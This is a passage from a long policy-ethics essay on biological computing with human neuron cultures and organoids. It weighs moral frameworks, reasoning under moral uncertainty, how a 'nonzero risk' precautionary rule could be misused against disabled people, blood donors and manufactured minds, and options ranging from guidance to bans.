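| Today's neuron chip | No restriction, because it isn't a sentience candidate | Proceed if it does anything useful that silicon can't | Proceed only if the donors agreed to computing |
| Sentience candidate used to study disease | License or pause, depending on whether anyone can detect distress | Proceed if the expected benefit, including animals spared, exceeds the expected suffering | Divided: ex ante contractualists allow it, strict Kantians may not |
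| The same candidate rented out for computing | Stop, because there are safer ways to compute | Usually stop, but perhaps allow spare time on tissue that already exists | Mostly stop; ex ante contractualists may allow it if the chance of suffering is low |
| System engineered to feel only pleasure | No objection if the design is reliable | Total utilitarians build it; those who care mainly about suffering see no reason to | No duty to build it; some Kantians object |

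*Today's neuron chip.* The frameworks disagree here because only the rule-based one considers how the company got the cells. Suppose the company has two identical racks of chips, one with cells from donors who agreed to their use in computing and the other with cells from donors who thought they were helping cancer research. A precautionary regulator who considers only suffering would treat the racks alike. A consequentialist would too, unless news about how the company got the cells damaged trust and reduced donations. On the rule-based view, the company should replace the cells in the second rack.

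*Studying disease.* Most of the disagreement is about whether a good purpose can justify a risk. Consequentialists compare the two directly and may need an actual probability. Under the precautionary tests, a regulator considers benefits only after finding a credible risk, and also asks whether a less drastic measure would be enough. An absolutist with a threshold ignores the benefits once the probability exceeds that threshold. A breakthrough for Alzheimer's disease could therefore change a consequentialist's answer but not the absolutist's. Ex ante contractualists are closer to consequentialists, but they compare the organoid with one patient, regardless of how many patients there are.

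Customers of FinalSpark have had remote access to organoids since 2023, according to the digital health publisher JMIR, though no one has shown that these organoids are sentience candidates. If a company grew sentience candidates to rent out, all three frameworks would usually count against it, because silicon could do most of the computing. The frameworks disagree if a hospital already keeps such an organoid for research and rents it out at night to help pay for the laboratory. If the extra signals caused no extra distress, a consequentialist would count a benefit and no additional harm. A Kantian would see a being that people now used to make money as well as for research. The precautionary regulator would ask whether the signals really cause no distress, and whether rental income might tempt the hospital to grow more organoids than it needs. That temptation seems the most realistic worry,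 and it could also persuade a consequentialist to forbid the practice.

If a system designed to feel only pleasure works as intended, a precautionary principle gives no reason to oppose it, because the principle concerns serious harm. A total utilitarian counts the pleasure as a benefit and may want to create a great deal of it. Many rule-based thinkers agree with Elmore that people have a duty not to create bad lives but no duty to create good ones. This asymmetry is surprisingly restrictive under uncertainty. If there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the system will be happy and a 0.1 per cent chance that a fault will make it miserable, the likely happiness gives no reason to build it, but the possible misery gives a reason not to. Only the system's usefulness to others could then justify the risk.

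Kantians can also object to the engineering. A system that enjoys every task its owner sets can never have a reason to refuse, and some people would see that as the most complete way of using a being. Others would say that a contented system has no complaint, and a contractualist would struggle to find anyone on whose behalf to object. The case is far from anything in today's laboratories. (Whether a ban on making such a system could itself wrong anyone is a separate question.)

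### Deciding when the theories conflict

A regulator can't wait for philosophers to agree. The closest precedent is Koplin and Wilkinson's case of chimeras, because scientists didn't know which mental capacities a chimera would have and philosophers didn't agree about which capacities matter. Koplin and Wilkinson set out two principles for such cases. Under the *moral status precautionary principle*, people should not do something if they reasonably fear that it would seriously harm beings with full moral status, the kind a normal human adult has. Under the weaker *moral status no alternative principle*, they may take that risk only if nothing else would bring the same benefit without it.

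No organoid is likely to have full moral status, so the principles need adjusting to cover any being that can suffer. The precautionary version would then also forbid research on mice, which is more than most of its supporters want. The no-alternative version fits the two uses of a sentience candidate rather well. It forbids renting out the tissue for tasks that silicon does equally well, because silicon can compute without the risk. It allows using the tissue to study a disease if the only other way is to experiment on mice, because that alternative is not harmless.

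Koplin and Wilkinson mainly argued that anyone who thinks uncertainty counts against farming chimeras for organs should think the same about farming ordinary pigs for meat, since we are uncertain about the minds of pigs too and organs are more important than meat. Pigs can use a joystick to move a cursor to a target on a screen, so a person who is troubled by neurons playing Pong but not by the treatment of pigs needs to explain the difference. A reply, *Harming animals for research and for food in conditions of moral uncertainty* (2019), distinguishes the ethical claim from the claim that many people object to farming chimeras but accept farming pigs. The ethical claim could be right even if few people were inconsistent in this way.

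Koplin and Wilkinson suspect that people underrate the moral status of pigs because they eat them, and may overrate that of chimeras because they are partly human. They describe an experiment in which students who had just eaten beef jerky were more inclined than those who had eaten cashew nuts to deny that food animals deserve moral consideration. In biological computing, the public could overrate the cells because they are human, while customers could underrate them because they are useful.

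Both principles are rules of thumb, and Koplin and Wilkinson don't think they are necessarily the best approach. Philosophers have proposed more general methods for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Suppose an ethics board must decide about disease research on a sentience candidate, and one member gives consequentialism a 60 per cent chance of being right and a strict duty-based view 40 per cent. The table shows an invented score for each option under each theory.

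| Option | Consequentialism (60%) | Duty-based view (40%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow freely | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Allow a few, under licence | 90 | 70 | 82 |
| Ban | 0 | 100 | 40 |

*Following the most likely theory* means acting on consequentialism and allowing the research freely. This is simple, but it ignores the other theory entirely, however much is at stake. The answer also depends on how people count theories. If the member split consequentialism into total utilitarian and suffering-focused versions, at 30 per cent each, the duty-based view would become the most likely and the answer would change to a ban, even though the member's beliefs had not changed.

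*Maximising expected choiceworthiness* means choosing the option with the highest weighted average choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for an option. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord devote a chapter to this method in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Here it favours the licence, which neither theory ranks first. An example from the philosopher Frank Jackson makes choosing such an option look sensible. A doctor can prescribe drug A, which relieves a skin complaint without curing it, or one of two other drugs. One of those is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The doctor should prescribe drug A, even though one of the other drugs is certain to be better.

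The two columns may not use the same scale. If breaking a duty is much worse than losing a benefit, the scores in the duty-based column should be larger. Multiplying them by anything above 4.5 changes the best option from a licence to a ban, and no one knows how to check what the right multiplier is. Absolute duties make this problem worse. As Tarsney explains, if a violation counts as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance that the absolutist is right outweighs everything else. If every option has some chance of violating an absolute duty and some chance of fulfilling one, the average is undefined. People who use this method therefore have to limit how much any theory can count, and their choice of limit partly decides the result.

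*Bargaining* does not require a common scale. The board imagines a delegate for each theory, with influence in proportion to the theory's probability, and asks what deal they would make. This works best when the board has several decisions to make together. The consequentialist delegate values disease research highly but cares very little about renting out tissue that silicon could replace. The duty-based delegate objects to both. They might agree to license a small amount of medical research and forbid the rentals. The consequentialist would give up almost nothing, and the duty-based delegate would prevent what could become the larger industry. A board that followed a single theory would be more likely to allow both or forbid both.

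The terms of such a deal depend on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. If the default is a halt, the delegate who wants medical research has to offer strict limits to get it. If the default is that anyone may proceed, the duty-based delegate has to ask for every limit and has little to offer in return. Britain is now roughly in the second position, since the Human Tissue Act doesn't cover organoids.

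## Testing whether the reasoning can be turned against minorities or manufactured minds

Campaigners impatient with weighted averages and bargaining may prefer a simple rule that forbids any act with a nonzero chance of creating suffering. The rule would stop biological computing at once, but it would also forbid almost everything else. No government could enforce it consistently, so officials would have to choose whom to enforce it against, and people who are already unpopular have reason to fear they would be chosen.

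Critics have made this objection in debates about artificial consciousness, human reproduction and blood donation, but nobody seems to have published it in full against biological computing. Krzanowski, writing about machines, remarked that Metzinger's reasoning would imply that people should stop having children. The closest argument about organoids comes from Ishida and colleagues, who say that a ban based on sentience is inconsistent with experiments on mice. Critics of the nonzero rule therefore have to draw on parallel debates, and some of the comparisons fit neurons on a chip better than others.

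### Why the rule would forbid having children

The rule forbids any act that has a nonzero probability of creating a being that suffers. That probability may be tiny for a flat culture of neurons, but it is almost 1 for a human birth, because nearly every child will at some point be ill, frightened or bereaved. A rule limited to severe suffering would also forbid every birth, because even if only one child in 100,000 had a life of unrelieved agony, no parents could be certain that theirs would not be that child.

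Some philosophers accept that conclusion. *Anti-natalism* is the view that having children is always or usually wrong, and its best-known defender is the South African David Benatar. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism*, he relies on an asymmetry rather than on risk. For someone who exists, pain is bad and pleasure is good. If that person had never existed, the absence of pain would still be good, but the absence of pleasure would not be bad, because nobody would miss it. He concludes that never existing has an advantage and no disadvantage, so no life with any pain in it is worth starting, although many lives are worth continuing. Benatar applies this to all sentient beings, which would include a sentient organoid even if it were mostly contented.

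Critics have challenged Benatar's asymmetry. Thaddeus Metz suggests that where nobody exists, the absence of pain is "not bad", just as the absence of pleasure is "not good". On this view, never existing has no advantage. Elizabeth Harman thinks Benatar confuses what is good for a person with what is good impersonally, since an absence of pain can't be good *for* somebody who never existed. David DeGrazia offers a simpler explanation of why people must avoid creating miserable lives but need not create happy ones. He argues that duties not to harm are stronger than duties to benefit, and that reproductive freedom also has value.

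In *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, Vance makes the academic argument closest to the placard rule, that every birth exposes the child to an unjustifiably high risk of severe harm, even if the child's life will be worth living overall. But objecting to "unjustifiably high" risk is much weaker than objecting to any "nonzero" risk, because it allows that some risks could be justified. Häyry and Sukenick, who are sympathetic to anti-natalism, find none of its standard arguments convincing, including the argument from the risk of an intolerable life. They attribute this to the arguments' focus on possible individuals who may never exist.

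Anyone who thinks it is permissible to have children has to reject the nonzero rule. This objection doesn't work against anti-natalists such as Benatar, but few supporters of a moratorium want to adopt his view. The rest need either a weaker rule or a relevant difference between a child and an organoid.

Metzinger's rule is already weaker, since his first premise allows people to increase suffering for very good reasons, and parents can plausibly claim to have some. But in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), which also mentions his proposed moratorium, he explored where his concern about suffering might lead. He imagined a benevolent superintelligence that studies human life, finds far more suffering than people admit to themselves, and concludes that it would be best if no more conscious beings came into existence. He calls this a tool for thinking, not a prediction, and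 accepts that the premise about the amount of suffering might be false. Still, critics who connect his moratorium with anti-natalism have some basis for it in his own writing.

### What makes an organoid different from a child

*Anti-natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds* (Chomanski, 2021) examines three arguments against creating conscious AI and concludes that each, applied consistently, would make having children morally problematic at best.

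One attempt to avoid this starts from consent. *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism* (Magnusson, 2026) describes the argument that parents impose serious harm on children who haven't agreed to it. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient to prevent something worse, but parents don't have that excuse, because a child who is never born faces nothing worse. Lang thinks Seana Shiffrin's influential version of this argument fails for children but succeeds for sentient AI. Lang's reason is that parents can reasonably expect their child to later endorse having been created, without self-delusion, while the makers of an AI can't.

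Lang's test would rule out creating a sentient organoid, because it couldn't endorse anything. But some children with profound cognitive disabilities will never be able to reflect on whether they are glad to exist. Their parents can hope that they will be happy, but not that they will endorse their creation. Lang says only that having children is *ordinarily* permissible, so this objection may have an answer. As it stands, the test seems to single out some of the people whom a rule about suffering most endangers, although it was meant to protect parents.

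*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) takes a better approach. It describes a hypothetical company, OpenMind, that creates a sentient AI called Emma and puts her through what amounts to many millennia of processing to make her safe. The company creates her as an instrument, with no plan to love her or promote her happiness for her own sake. It can foresee the harm it will inflict, which is far greater than any in a typical human life. And unlike parents, a company doesn't raise offspring as part of a worthwhile life. One can therefore think that OpenMind wrongs Emma without thinking that parents wrong their children.

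Some of these differences apply to an organoid grown for computing. The company would create it as an instrument, and no one's life would be less complete without it. The enormous duration doesn't apply, since the tissue dies within months, and nobody can yet foresee what would harm it. None of the differences depends on how well the created being can think, so they give no reason to treat a disabled child's birth as more suspect than any other. They also fit a battery hen fairly well, which counts in their favour because a principle about creating beings for use should cover farming.

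### Disability and the expressivist objection

No government would forbid all births, so a rule condemning every birth would in practice be applied only to some. Conklin (2023) discusses past anti-natalist policies in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, a paper about AI systems whose interests might outweigh those of humans. India's mass sterilisation in the 1970s and China's one-child policy attacked women's reproductive autonomy. Eugenicists went further and blamed society's evils on particular populations, usually singled out by income, race, religion or supposed defects such as low intelligence.

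Replacing "nonzero" with a moderate threshold makes this danger greater. Suppose a law forbade creating any being with more than a 10 per cent chance of severe suffering. It would allow most births but forbid those of children with certain genetic conditions. The nonzero rule is absurd, but it would at least apply to all parents equally, whereas under the moderate rule officials would rank children by expected suffering.

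Disability advocates have long objected to rankings of this kind. According to the *expressivist objection*, which the bioethicist Adrienne Asch did much to develop, choosing against a fetus or embryo because of a disability expresses a hurtful judgement about people who have that disability, and implies that a single trait is enough to decide that someone should not be born. The philosopher Allen Buchanan replied that parents can want to avoid a disability such as blindness without thinking less of people who have it. James Lindemann Nelson argued that a private choice isn't a message, because parents act for many reasons and no convention determines what their choice means.

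Both replies defend parents better than they defend governments. A government states its reasons for a law in public, and anyone with a listed condition can read them. Christine Overall worried that anti-natalism might lead to violence against pregnant women and more killing of baby girls. Benatar answered that she had given no specific evidence and that he was talking about morality, not law, since contraception and abortion should never be compulsory. A campaigner for a moratorium backed by law can't rely on that distinction between morality and law, because the moratorium would be compulsory.

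Another of Benatar's arguments shows how suffering-based reasoning can go wrong for disabled people. He claims that most people overrate their own lives because they are naturally optimistic and adapt to misfortune. Disabled people have heard a version of this from doctors who discount what they report about their lives. DeGrazia thinks that when so many people are glad to exist, their gladness is evidence that their lives are good. Scientists have to estimate an organoid's welfare from outside because it can't report anything, but there is much less excuse for doing so with adults who can speak for themselves.

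The same caution applies to Metzinger's earlier comparison of the first conscious machines with infants bred to have cognitive disabilities. A decent committee would refuse to let scientists breed any infants as research material, with or without disabilities, but a reader could think the proposal is horrifying because of the disabilities.

### When the suspects are a group of people

Blood donation is the best-documented case of precaution against a minority. From 1983 the United States banned for life any blood donor who was a man and had ever had sex with a man, as Bioethics Today's *And the Ban Played On* recounts. The ban had a serious purpose, because transfusions infected a very large number of people in the 1980s. Timmermann (2017), in *The precautionary principle and the social institution of blood donation*, notes that several thousand died. Patients who need blood from many donors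 had particular reason to ask for strict rules, and they still do.

The tests then improved much faster than the policy. *Good Public Health Policy, Better Public Health Law* (2018) grants that general exclusions may have been justified when HIV was hard to detect and treat, but argues that they were no longer necessary or proportionate. In 2015, according to Irish Legal News' *ECJ delivers mixed ruling on gay blood ban*, the European Union's highest court allowed such bans where current evidence showed a high risk, but pointed to less onerous methods, such as questionnaires and interviews about individual behaviour.

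Several countries have since adopted those methods. Flannagan, Davison and colleagues (2024) describe a British project in *Determining the strength of evidence for an association between sexual indicators*. The project reviewed the evidence on eight possible screening indicators, including condom use, the number of recent partners and earlier infections. In May 2023 the American regulator, the FDA, dropped its questions about men who have sex with men and began asking every donor the same questions about individual risk.

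*Effect of donor exclusion criteria on blood safety and volume of donations*, a review of modelling studies, found that relaxing the rules raised the HIV risk in every plausible scenario, by between 0.001 and 0.120 infected units per million donations. That is at most about two extra infected units a year across the roughly 17 million donations in the World Health Organization's European region. The nonzero rule forbids any added chance of harm, so it would have kept the ban permanently. Applied evenly, it would also have closed the blood service, since no donor is free of risk.

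Data from England are less clear-cut than the models. *Pre‐exposure prophylaxis use in blood donors in England* reports that syphilis cases among gay and bisexual male donors rose from 68 in the three and a half years before individual assessment to 170 in the three and a half years after. Cases among other male donors also rose, from 133 to 227. Testing found these infections in donors, not in patients who received blood, and some increase was likely once more gay men could donate. The figures are a reason to keep monitoring, but not nearly enough to justify a return to the ban.

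Individual assessment can also still exclude a whole category of people. In *Lift the Blood Ban but Don't Penalize PrEP Users*, Dorfman (2023) welcomed the American reform but objected that it still excludes everyone who takes PrEP, medicine that prevents HIV infection. The FDA's reason is that PrEP can delay the detection of HIV in a blood test. This reason is better than the old one because it concerns a measurable effect, although Dorfman thinks the exclusion is needlessly stigmatising.

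Excluding people causes harms that an estimate of infections leaves out. Timmermann points out that people who want to give blood and can't are forced to free-ride on other people's donations. Groups that have faced discrimination may also stop trusting the health system, so he argues that the authorities owe them a public justification. A strict rule can even defeat its own purpose if donors respond by hiding their sexual history. Saxton, Tan and colleagues (2026) mention this danger in *Eligibility to donate blood under an individual donor assessment policy*, a study of New Zealand's change to individual assessment.

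A rule on biological computing could make a similar mistake if it sorted tissue by donor. Scientists often grow organoids from patients' cells to study their illness. A cautious regulator might reason that tissue from people with depression is more likely to suffer, and forbid its use. Nothing supports inferring an organoid's feelings from its donor's illness, and the ban would shut those patients out of research meant to help them. Birch's brainstem rule avoids this problem because it applies only to organoids with a brainstem, whoever donated the cells.

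### Minds that were never supposed to exist

A government might ban a kind of mind for that mind's own protection and then treat any that exist as contraband. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds* quotes a declaration that shows how easily these two steps combine. It calls for AI systems to have no legal personhood and adds that they "should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". Denying personhood wrongs nobody if every engineer follows the design rule, but if one engineer breaks it, the resulting system is denied the personhood it deserves.

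Supporters of such bans usually have kinder motives. *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience* points to how people have treated animals and human outsiders, and warns that artificial beings may look too unfamiliar to arouse empathy. Woolfe's *Digital Antinatalism* (2021) discusses this lack of empathy as a possible reason to avoid creating sentient AI but not children. These fears are reasonable, but a law stating that a kind of mind should not exist could strengthen the indifference its supporters worry about.

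China's one-child policy shows how this can happen to people. Many children born outside the quota had no household registration, which made it hard for them to go to school or see a doctor. The state was penalising children for births it had prohibited. But many countries prohibit reproductive cloning, and hardly anyone thinks a cloned child would have fewer rights than other children. A ban on creating a being doesn't have to lower that being's status if the law decides separately how to treat it once it exists.

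Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed that two beings with the same capacities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) similarly argues that some possible AIs would deserve about as much consideration as humans, and calls refusing it on the basis of species alone "noxious bigotry". That phrase fits a hypothetical AI that has friends and family. An organoid would have far simpler interests, but the point about origin still applies, because if it can suffer, it doesn't suffer less when someone has grown it illegally.

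### Protecting tissue because it is human

A third misuse would be to protect human neurons while ignoring everything else that might feel. Zilio and Lavazza objected to basing rules for organoids on consciousness alone, and wanted to add an "ontological" criterion based on what kind of thing a being is. They thought most people would not give equal status to a human organoid, an animal and an AI, even if all three were equally conscious. Browning and Veit replied that they don't share this intuition, that nobody has shown how common it is, and that it may come from an inflated sense of human importance. Consciousness has an obvious connection with suffering, whereas Zilio and Lavazza had not explained why the kind of thing a being is should matter.

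Browning and Veit are right about suffering, because it would be hard to say why the same unpleasant experience mattered in a human culture but not in a mouse culture. This matters in practice for biological computing because DishBrain used neurons from both species. A moratorium on human neurons could lead companies to use mouse neurons instead, and it would do nothing to protect software.

Appearance can mislead, as species can. Ishida and colleagues observe that organoids seem more impressive than flat cultures because they are solid and remind people of small brains. But scientifically the two are on a spectrum, and some treatments make the electrical activity of flat cultures more complex. A law that regulated anything called an organoid and exempted anything called a culture would distinguish tissues by appearance. The shape of a tissue shouldn't by itself settle whether it is a sentience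 candidate, though this doesn't imply that present flat cultures are candidates.

Rules about donor consent are a legitimate exception. As long as a law presents them as protection for donors, they don't imply that human tissue suffers more.

### Whether a consciousness test could harm unconscious patients

Zilio and Lavazza's criticism also seems to reflect a worry that, if consciousness earns protection, a possibly conscious organoid might rank above a human being who has permanently lost consciousness. Browning and Veit think this fear is unfounded, for two reasons. First, precautions should be proportionate to how rich a being's experience is likely to be, so an organoid with minimal consciousness would get minimal protection, mainly against suffering. Second, rules for organoids need not determine how we treat patients, who have other claims to protection. A patient in a vegetative state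 may still be conscious or may recover, was conscious in the past, and may have a family who cares. An embryo's status can likewise depend on the person it might become.

The first reply limits what an organoid gets but doesn't secure anything for the patient. The second is stronger. It depends on the point in *Consciousness and the ethics of human brain organoid research* that consciousness can be *sufficient* for some moral status without being *necessary* for it. Metzinger's ethics lacks this safeguard because he claims that *only* sentient beings have moral standing, which would leave a permanently unconscious patient with none. A moratorium can be justified without that claim, so its supporters would do well to drop it.

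Browning and Veit also say that protecting animals such as octopuses on grounds of sentience has not had the effects that Zilio and Lavazza feared. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because doctors don't assess patients with the methods that biologists use on octopuses. Organoid research is more closely connected to patient care, since the perturbational complexity index came from work on patients and hospitals could adopt a version refined on organoids. An insurer might then treat a low score as proof that a patient isn't conscious, although a test designed for tissue could easily miss consciousness in an injured brain. It would be safer to use such tests only to add protection, so that no patient loses existing protection because of a negative result.

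Infants born without most of their brain remain a difficult case. They have probably never been conscious and probably never will be. Of the grounds that Browning and Veit list, only the family's attachment clearly applies. Someone who wants firmer protection has to say that being human matters too, which brings back part of Zilio and Lavazza's view, or that relationships can give a being moral status. Browning, Veit and Lavazza all helped write Ishida and colleagues' 2026 Asia Pacific paper, which treats sentience as an important basis for moral status but leaves room for others, including relationships.

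### Sentience as an accusation

Under the nonzero rule, anyone could stop a machine by saying that it might suffer. A maker of silicon chips could say it about neurons, a maker of flat cultures could say it about organoids, and people who dislike stem cell research for other reasons could say it about the whole field. There is no evidence that anyone has done this. Even the Novel Minds Project doesn't say that current machines suffer, and in the European dispute over crabs and lobsters, the lobbying was against protection.

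A company might also benefit from claiming that its own product is sentient. The declaration that opposed AI personhood also includes a principle that no AI may serve as a liability shield for the people who deploy it. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds* gives this concern as the likely reason for the ban on personhood. The owner of a biological computer could similarly protest a regulator's order to shut it down by claiming that this would kill someone.

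Allegations can do damage even if regulators don't believe them. Ishida and colleagues warn that if people come to think, rightly or wrongly, that organoids can suffer, treatment that looks cruel could erode trust in science. They advise scientists not to dismiss such fears, even those without a scientific basis, because they may express existing distrust.

An allegation can be true even if the motive behind it is bad, such as a chip manufacturer's greed. The sensible response is to ask for the supporting theory and evidence, as Birch does, and to ask the same of a company that says its product feels nothing. The nonzero rule makes those questions pointless, because a bare possibility of suffering is enough to satisfy it.

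### Three replies to the objection

Defenders of precaution can make three replies. The first is that failing to create a being is different from harming one that exists. As Metzinger notes, possible people who do not yet exist don't suffer, and the same is true of possible organoids, so a moratorium wrongs none of them. A total utilitarian would still count the lost value of happy minds. The second is that the principle is meant to protect the possible victim, which makes it very unlike a rule against a despised minority. The third is that precaution must count the harms on both sides, including those it causes.

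| Misuse | Not creating is different from harming | The principle protects the possible victim | Count harms on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding a group, as in blood donation | No help to donors, who already exist | No help, because patients are possible victims too | Works if officials keep the evidence up to date |
| Preventing disabled people's births | Answers for the unborn, but not for parents or living disabled people | Can make it worse by presenting exclusion as kindness | Works only if disabled people's own accounts count |
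| Treating existing minds as illegitimate | Works, because the being now exists | Works, because the being is the one to protect | Works if its interests count |
| Protecting only human tissue | No help | Works, because anything that suffers is a victim | Helps by counting the animals used instead |
| Weakening protection for unconscious patients | No help | Little help to a patient who can't suffer | Works if patients' other claims count |
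| Alleging sentience to block a rival | No help | Can make it worse, because anyone can claim to speak for the victim | Helps only if claims need evidence |

The second reply sounds the most humane but is the least reliable. Eugenicists sometimes said that they were sparing children a life of suffering, and the blood ban really did aim to protect patients. Counting both sides helps most, and as in the debate with Sunstein, it also stops the principle from forbidding its own remedies. But the result depends on who does the counting. Officials who assume that a disabled life is mostly misery can do the calculation carefully and still reach an ugly result.

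### A principle that survives

The misuses can be blocked only by combining the replies with two further conditions, a standard of evidence and a limit on what the principle covers. One version runs as follows:

*People who make or use a system for purposes other than its own good should take proportionate precautions if evidence about that kind of system gives a realistic possibility that it can suffer. They should count the harm that the precautions would do. A being that exists keeps its claims however it came to exist, and a lack of consciousness never cancels protection that someone has on other grounds.*

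Birch's standard of evidence makes strategic allegations harder, though a determined lobbyist could still exaggerate weak results. The words "kind of system" direct attention to features such as a working brainstem instead of the donor's identity. The phrase "can suffer" covers a mouse culture as well as a human one. Neither the standard nor the wording gives a government authority over groups of people.

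The principle covers only systems made for other purposes, so it excludes ordinary parenthood without ranking children by their expected suffering. There is a reason for this limit apart from avoiding an awkward conclusion. The maker of a tool can usually reach the same goal in another way, and restricting toolmaking doesn't interfere with anyone's body or family. Parents who conceive a child partly to help a sick sibling are a borderline case, and the principle would require them to look after the child for its own sake, as good parents do anyway. It would apply in full to breeding animals for food, which some supporters of a moratorium may not welcome.

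Like parents, someone who created a mind purely for that mind's own good would be exempt from the principle, but would take on duties like a parent's. A company could not gain this exemption just by saying it cared about its organoids. It would have to run its business for their benefit, which is hard to reconcile with renting them out.

The clause about existing beings would matter most if a restriction failed. If a laboratory broke a moratorium and grew an organoid with a working brainstem, the regulator would first have to consider whether the tissue might be in distress and whether an anaesthetic could prevent it, whereas police who found illegal drugs would simply destroy them. Ending the organoid's life might still be the kindest course, but the regulator would have to justify this by the organoid's own interests rather than by the fact that it was grown illegally.

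## Choosing and drafting a restriction

Officials who accept that precautions should be proportionate must still choose which rule to write, and a moratorium is only one possibility. Governments can also combine rules, for instance by issuing guidance for flat cultures and requiring licences for more complex tissue.

### From guidance to a full ban

Published guidance is the mildest option. Experts can write it quickly and revise it as the science changes. China's 2025 guidelines on organoids have eight broad requirements, including specialised ethics committees and a process for asking donors again when research takes an unexpected direction. But they don't yet include numerical thresholds, according to *Neural organoids*, a May 2026 report from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. Guidance works only if people choose to follow it. Universities have good reason to, because funders can attach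 conditions to grants and journals can reject papers, but a company that rents out computing time doesn't need grants or publications.

Under ethical review, a committee must approve each experiment in advance, as in British animal research. A similar committee for organoids could approve an epilepsy study and refuse a fraud-detection service that used the same tissue. Because the committee sees one application at a time, it may not notice when many small risks add up. Companies that sell access to living neurons currently set their own review rules. Clubic's *À Singapour, ce data center utilise des neurones humains pour faire fonctionner l'IA* reports that Cortical Labs asks its customers to obtain ethics approval before they use a CL1. FinalSpark's customers don't have to disclose what they intend to do with its organoids.

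Licensing makes unapproved work illegal. British animal research needs three licences, for the establishment, the researcher and the project. A licensing authority can inspect laboratories, attach conditions, let licences expire and limit the total amount of work, which a local committee can't do. But licensing needs a law and a competent regulator, and the paperwork is hardest on small laboratories. Britain couldn't use its existing animal licences, because the law covers living vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives), not human tissue.

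A moratorium triggered by evidence places little burden on developers until a defined warning sign appears, such as a working brainstem. Developers also know in advance which tissue to avoid. But somebody has to look for the sign, and a company that would have to shut down if it found one has a reason not to run the test. The rule must therefore require testing and publication of the results. The same tissue may also be in hundreds of machines by the time a sign appears.

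A ban on commercial use would let research continue while limiting the scale of any harm and the growth of an industry that might later resist regulation. Most countries make a similar distinction when they allow organ donation but forbid the sale of organs. However, whether tissue suffers doesn't depend on who pays for it, and the ban wouldn't protect organoids in university laboratories. It could also stop useful medical work by commercial drug developers. A ban only on selling computing would be narrower, but it could still affect customers who use the computing for medical purposes.

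A full ban is the easiest restriction to state and enforce, because an inspector who finds neurons on electrodes doesn't have to determine what they are for. It also gives the most protection if today's tissue can suffer after all. But it is worst for patients, keeps some laboratories dependent on animals, and stops the experiments that could show whether it was necessary. Even a strict law may become less effective as methods change. German law lets scientists use human embryonic stem cells only from lines created before 1 May 2007, but it doesn't cover stem cells made from adult skin or blood, which can also grow into neural organoids.

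### What expert bodies recommend

The main expert groups favour guidance and monitoring over prohibition. The Nuffield Council's working group concluded that current neural organoids lack the biological complexity that might indicate a capacity for sentience. It knew of no other evidence that they needed statutory protection, so it called new primary legislation "premature, and a disproportionate response".

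The group wants regular reviews of that judgement because a law passed too early may impose limits out of proportion to the risk, while waiting too long leaves scientists unsure what is allowed. A scandal during that wait could also provoke a hasty overreaction. The group's first recommendation is therefore that the government work out in advance how it would regulate new biotechnologies, so that it can act quickly if the evidence changes.

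Most of the other recommendations in *Neural organoids* are softer. The group wants universities and companies to log every organoid project internally, and regulators, funders and tissue banks to discuss how to collect the data nationally. It admits that no organisation is an obvious host for a national register and that only a new law could compel laboratories to contribute. It also wants guidance listing possible signs of emerging sentience, which would prompt closer ethical scrutiny but should not be taken to mean that the research must stop. This is much weaker than an automatic pause, because a committee could find that an organoid has a working brainstem and still let the project continue.

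The report says little about biocomputing. It describes the CL1 and FinalSpark's service in a section on future directions and mentions the controversy over terms such as "organoid intelligence", but none of its nine recommendations is specifically about computing. It mainly covers self-organising three-dimensional tissue, so its advice against legislation isn't about a data centre full of flat cultures. The argument from lack of complexity applies even more strongly to those cultures, but the group didn't consider how the risk changes when a company runs a thousand of them. The report also says that tissue may be more likely to be a sentience candidate if a connection to a computer system lets it interact with its surroundings, and every CL1 has such a connection.

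A new British alliance could fill this gap. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced in *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* (29 October 2026) that it would lead the group in writing best practice guidance. Members include the Human Tissue Authority and the government unit that licenses animal research. They will consider organoids combined with "computational technologies", and the guidance is likely to cover consent, animal welfare and a shared understanding of sentience. But a company could ignore it, because it will only be guidance.

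The most prominent international proposal also stops short of a ban. In *The need for a global effort to attend to human neural organoid and assembloid research*, published in *Science*, Pașca, Arlotta and fifteen colleagues (2025) argued that the field is moving so fast that new developments will soon challenge any conclusions about it. They therefore called for a continuing international process, run by an existing organisation or a new one, to gather information, promote discussion and offer guidance when needed.

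Four days after the article appeared, Pașca and Greely brought seventy scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and policymakers to Asilomar in California. The Asilomar Conference report explains why they thought existing oversight was too slow. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, has substantially revised them only three times in 18 years. The guidelines require scientists to report work on organoids in a dish, but not to submit it for review, however complex the tissue. Insoo Hyun, a bioethicist who helped write the current version, told NPR that the group had taken a "wait and see attitude" five years earlier, and that the technology had become concerning rather quickly.

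The working groups at Asilomar generally preferred "light touch" guidance to binding regulation. In their report, they warn against premature prohibition, arguing that it seems unwarranted to restrict research because of speculation when nobody knows what organoids might become. This is a good objection to the nonzero rule, but a working brainstem would be evidence rather than speculation. The groups partly accept this, since they also say that humility "cuts both ways" and suggest mandatory ethical review once an organoid reaches some combination of size, complexity and function.

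The participants' priorities are clearest in their list of ways oversight could fail. It includes bureaucracy, lack of money, lack of support from scientists and unnecessary delays to ethical research, but not failing to notice an organoid that has begun to suffer. Patient advocates at the meeting said they didn't want research to slow down, and many of the scientists make organoids themselves. Their knowledge is essential, but they have a stake in the outcome. The report also calls the questions about biocomputing "largely theoretical". That may be right about organoids, but when the report came out in September 2026, Cortical Labs was already renting out flat cultures from a data centre.

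### Three earlier restrictions

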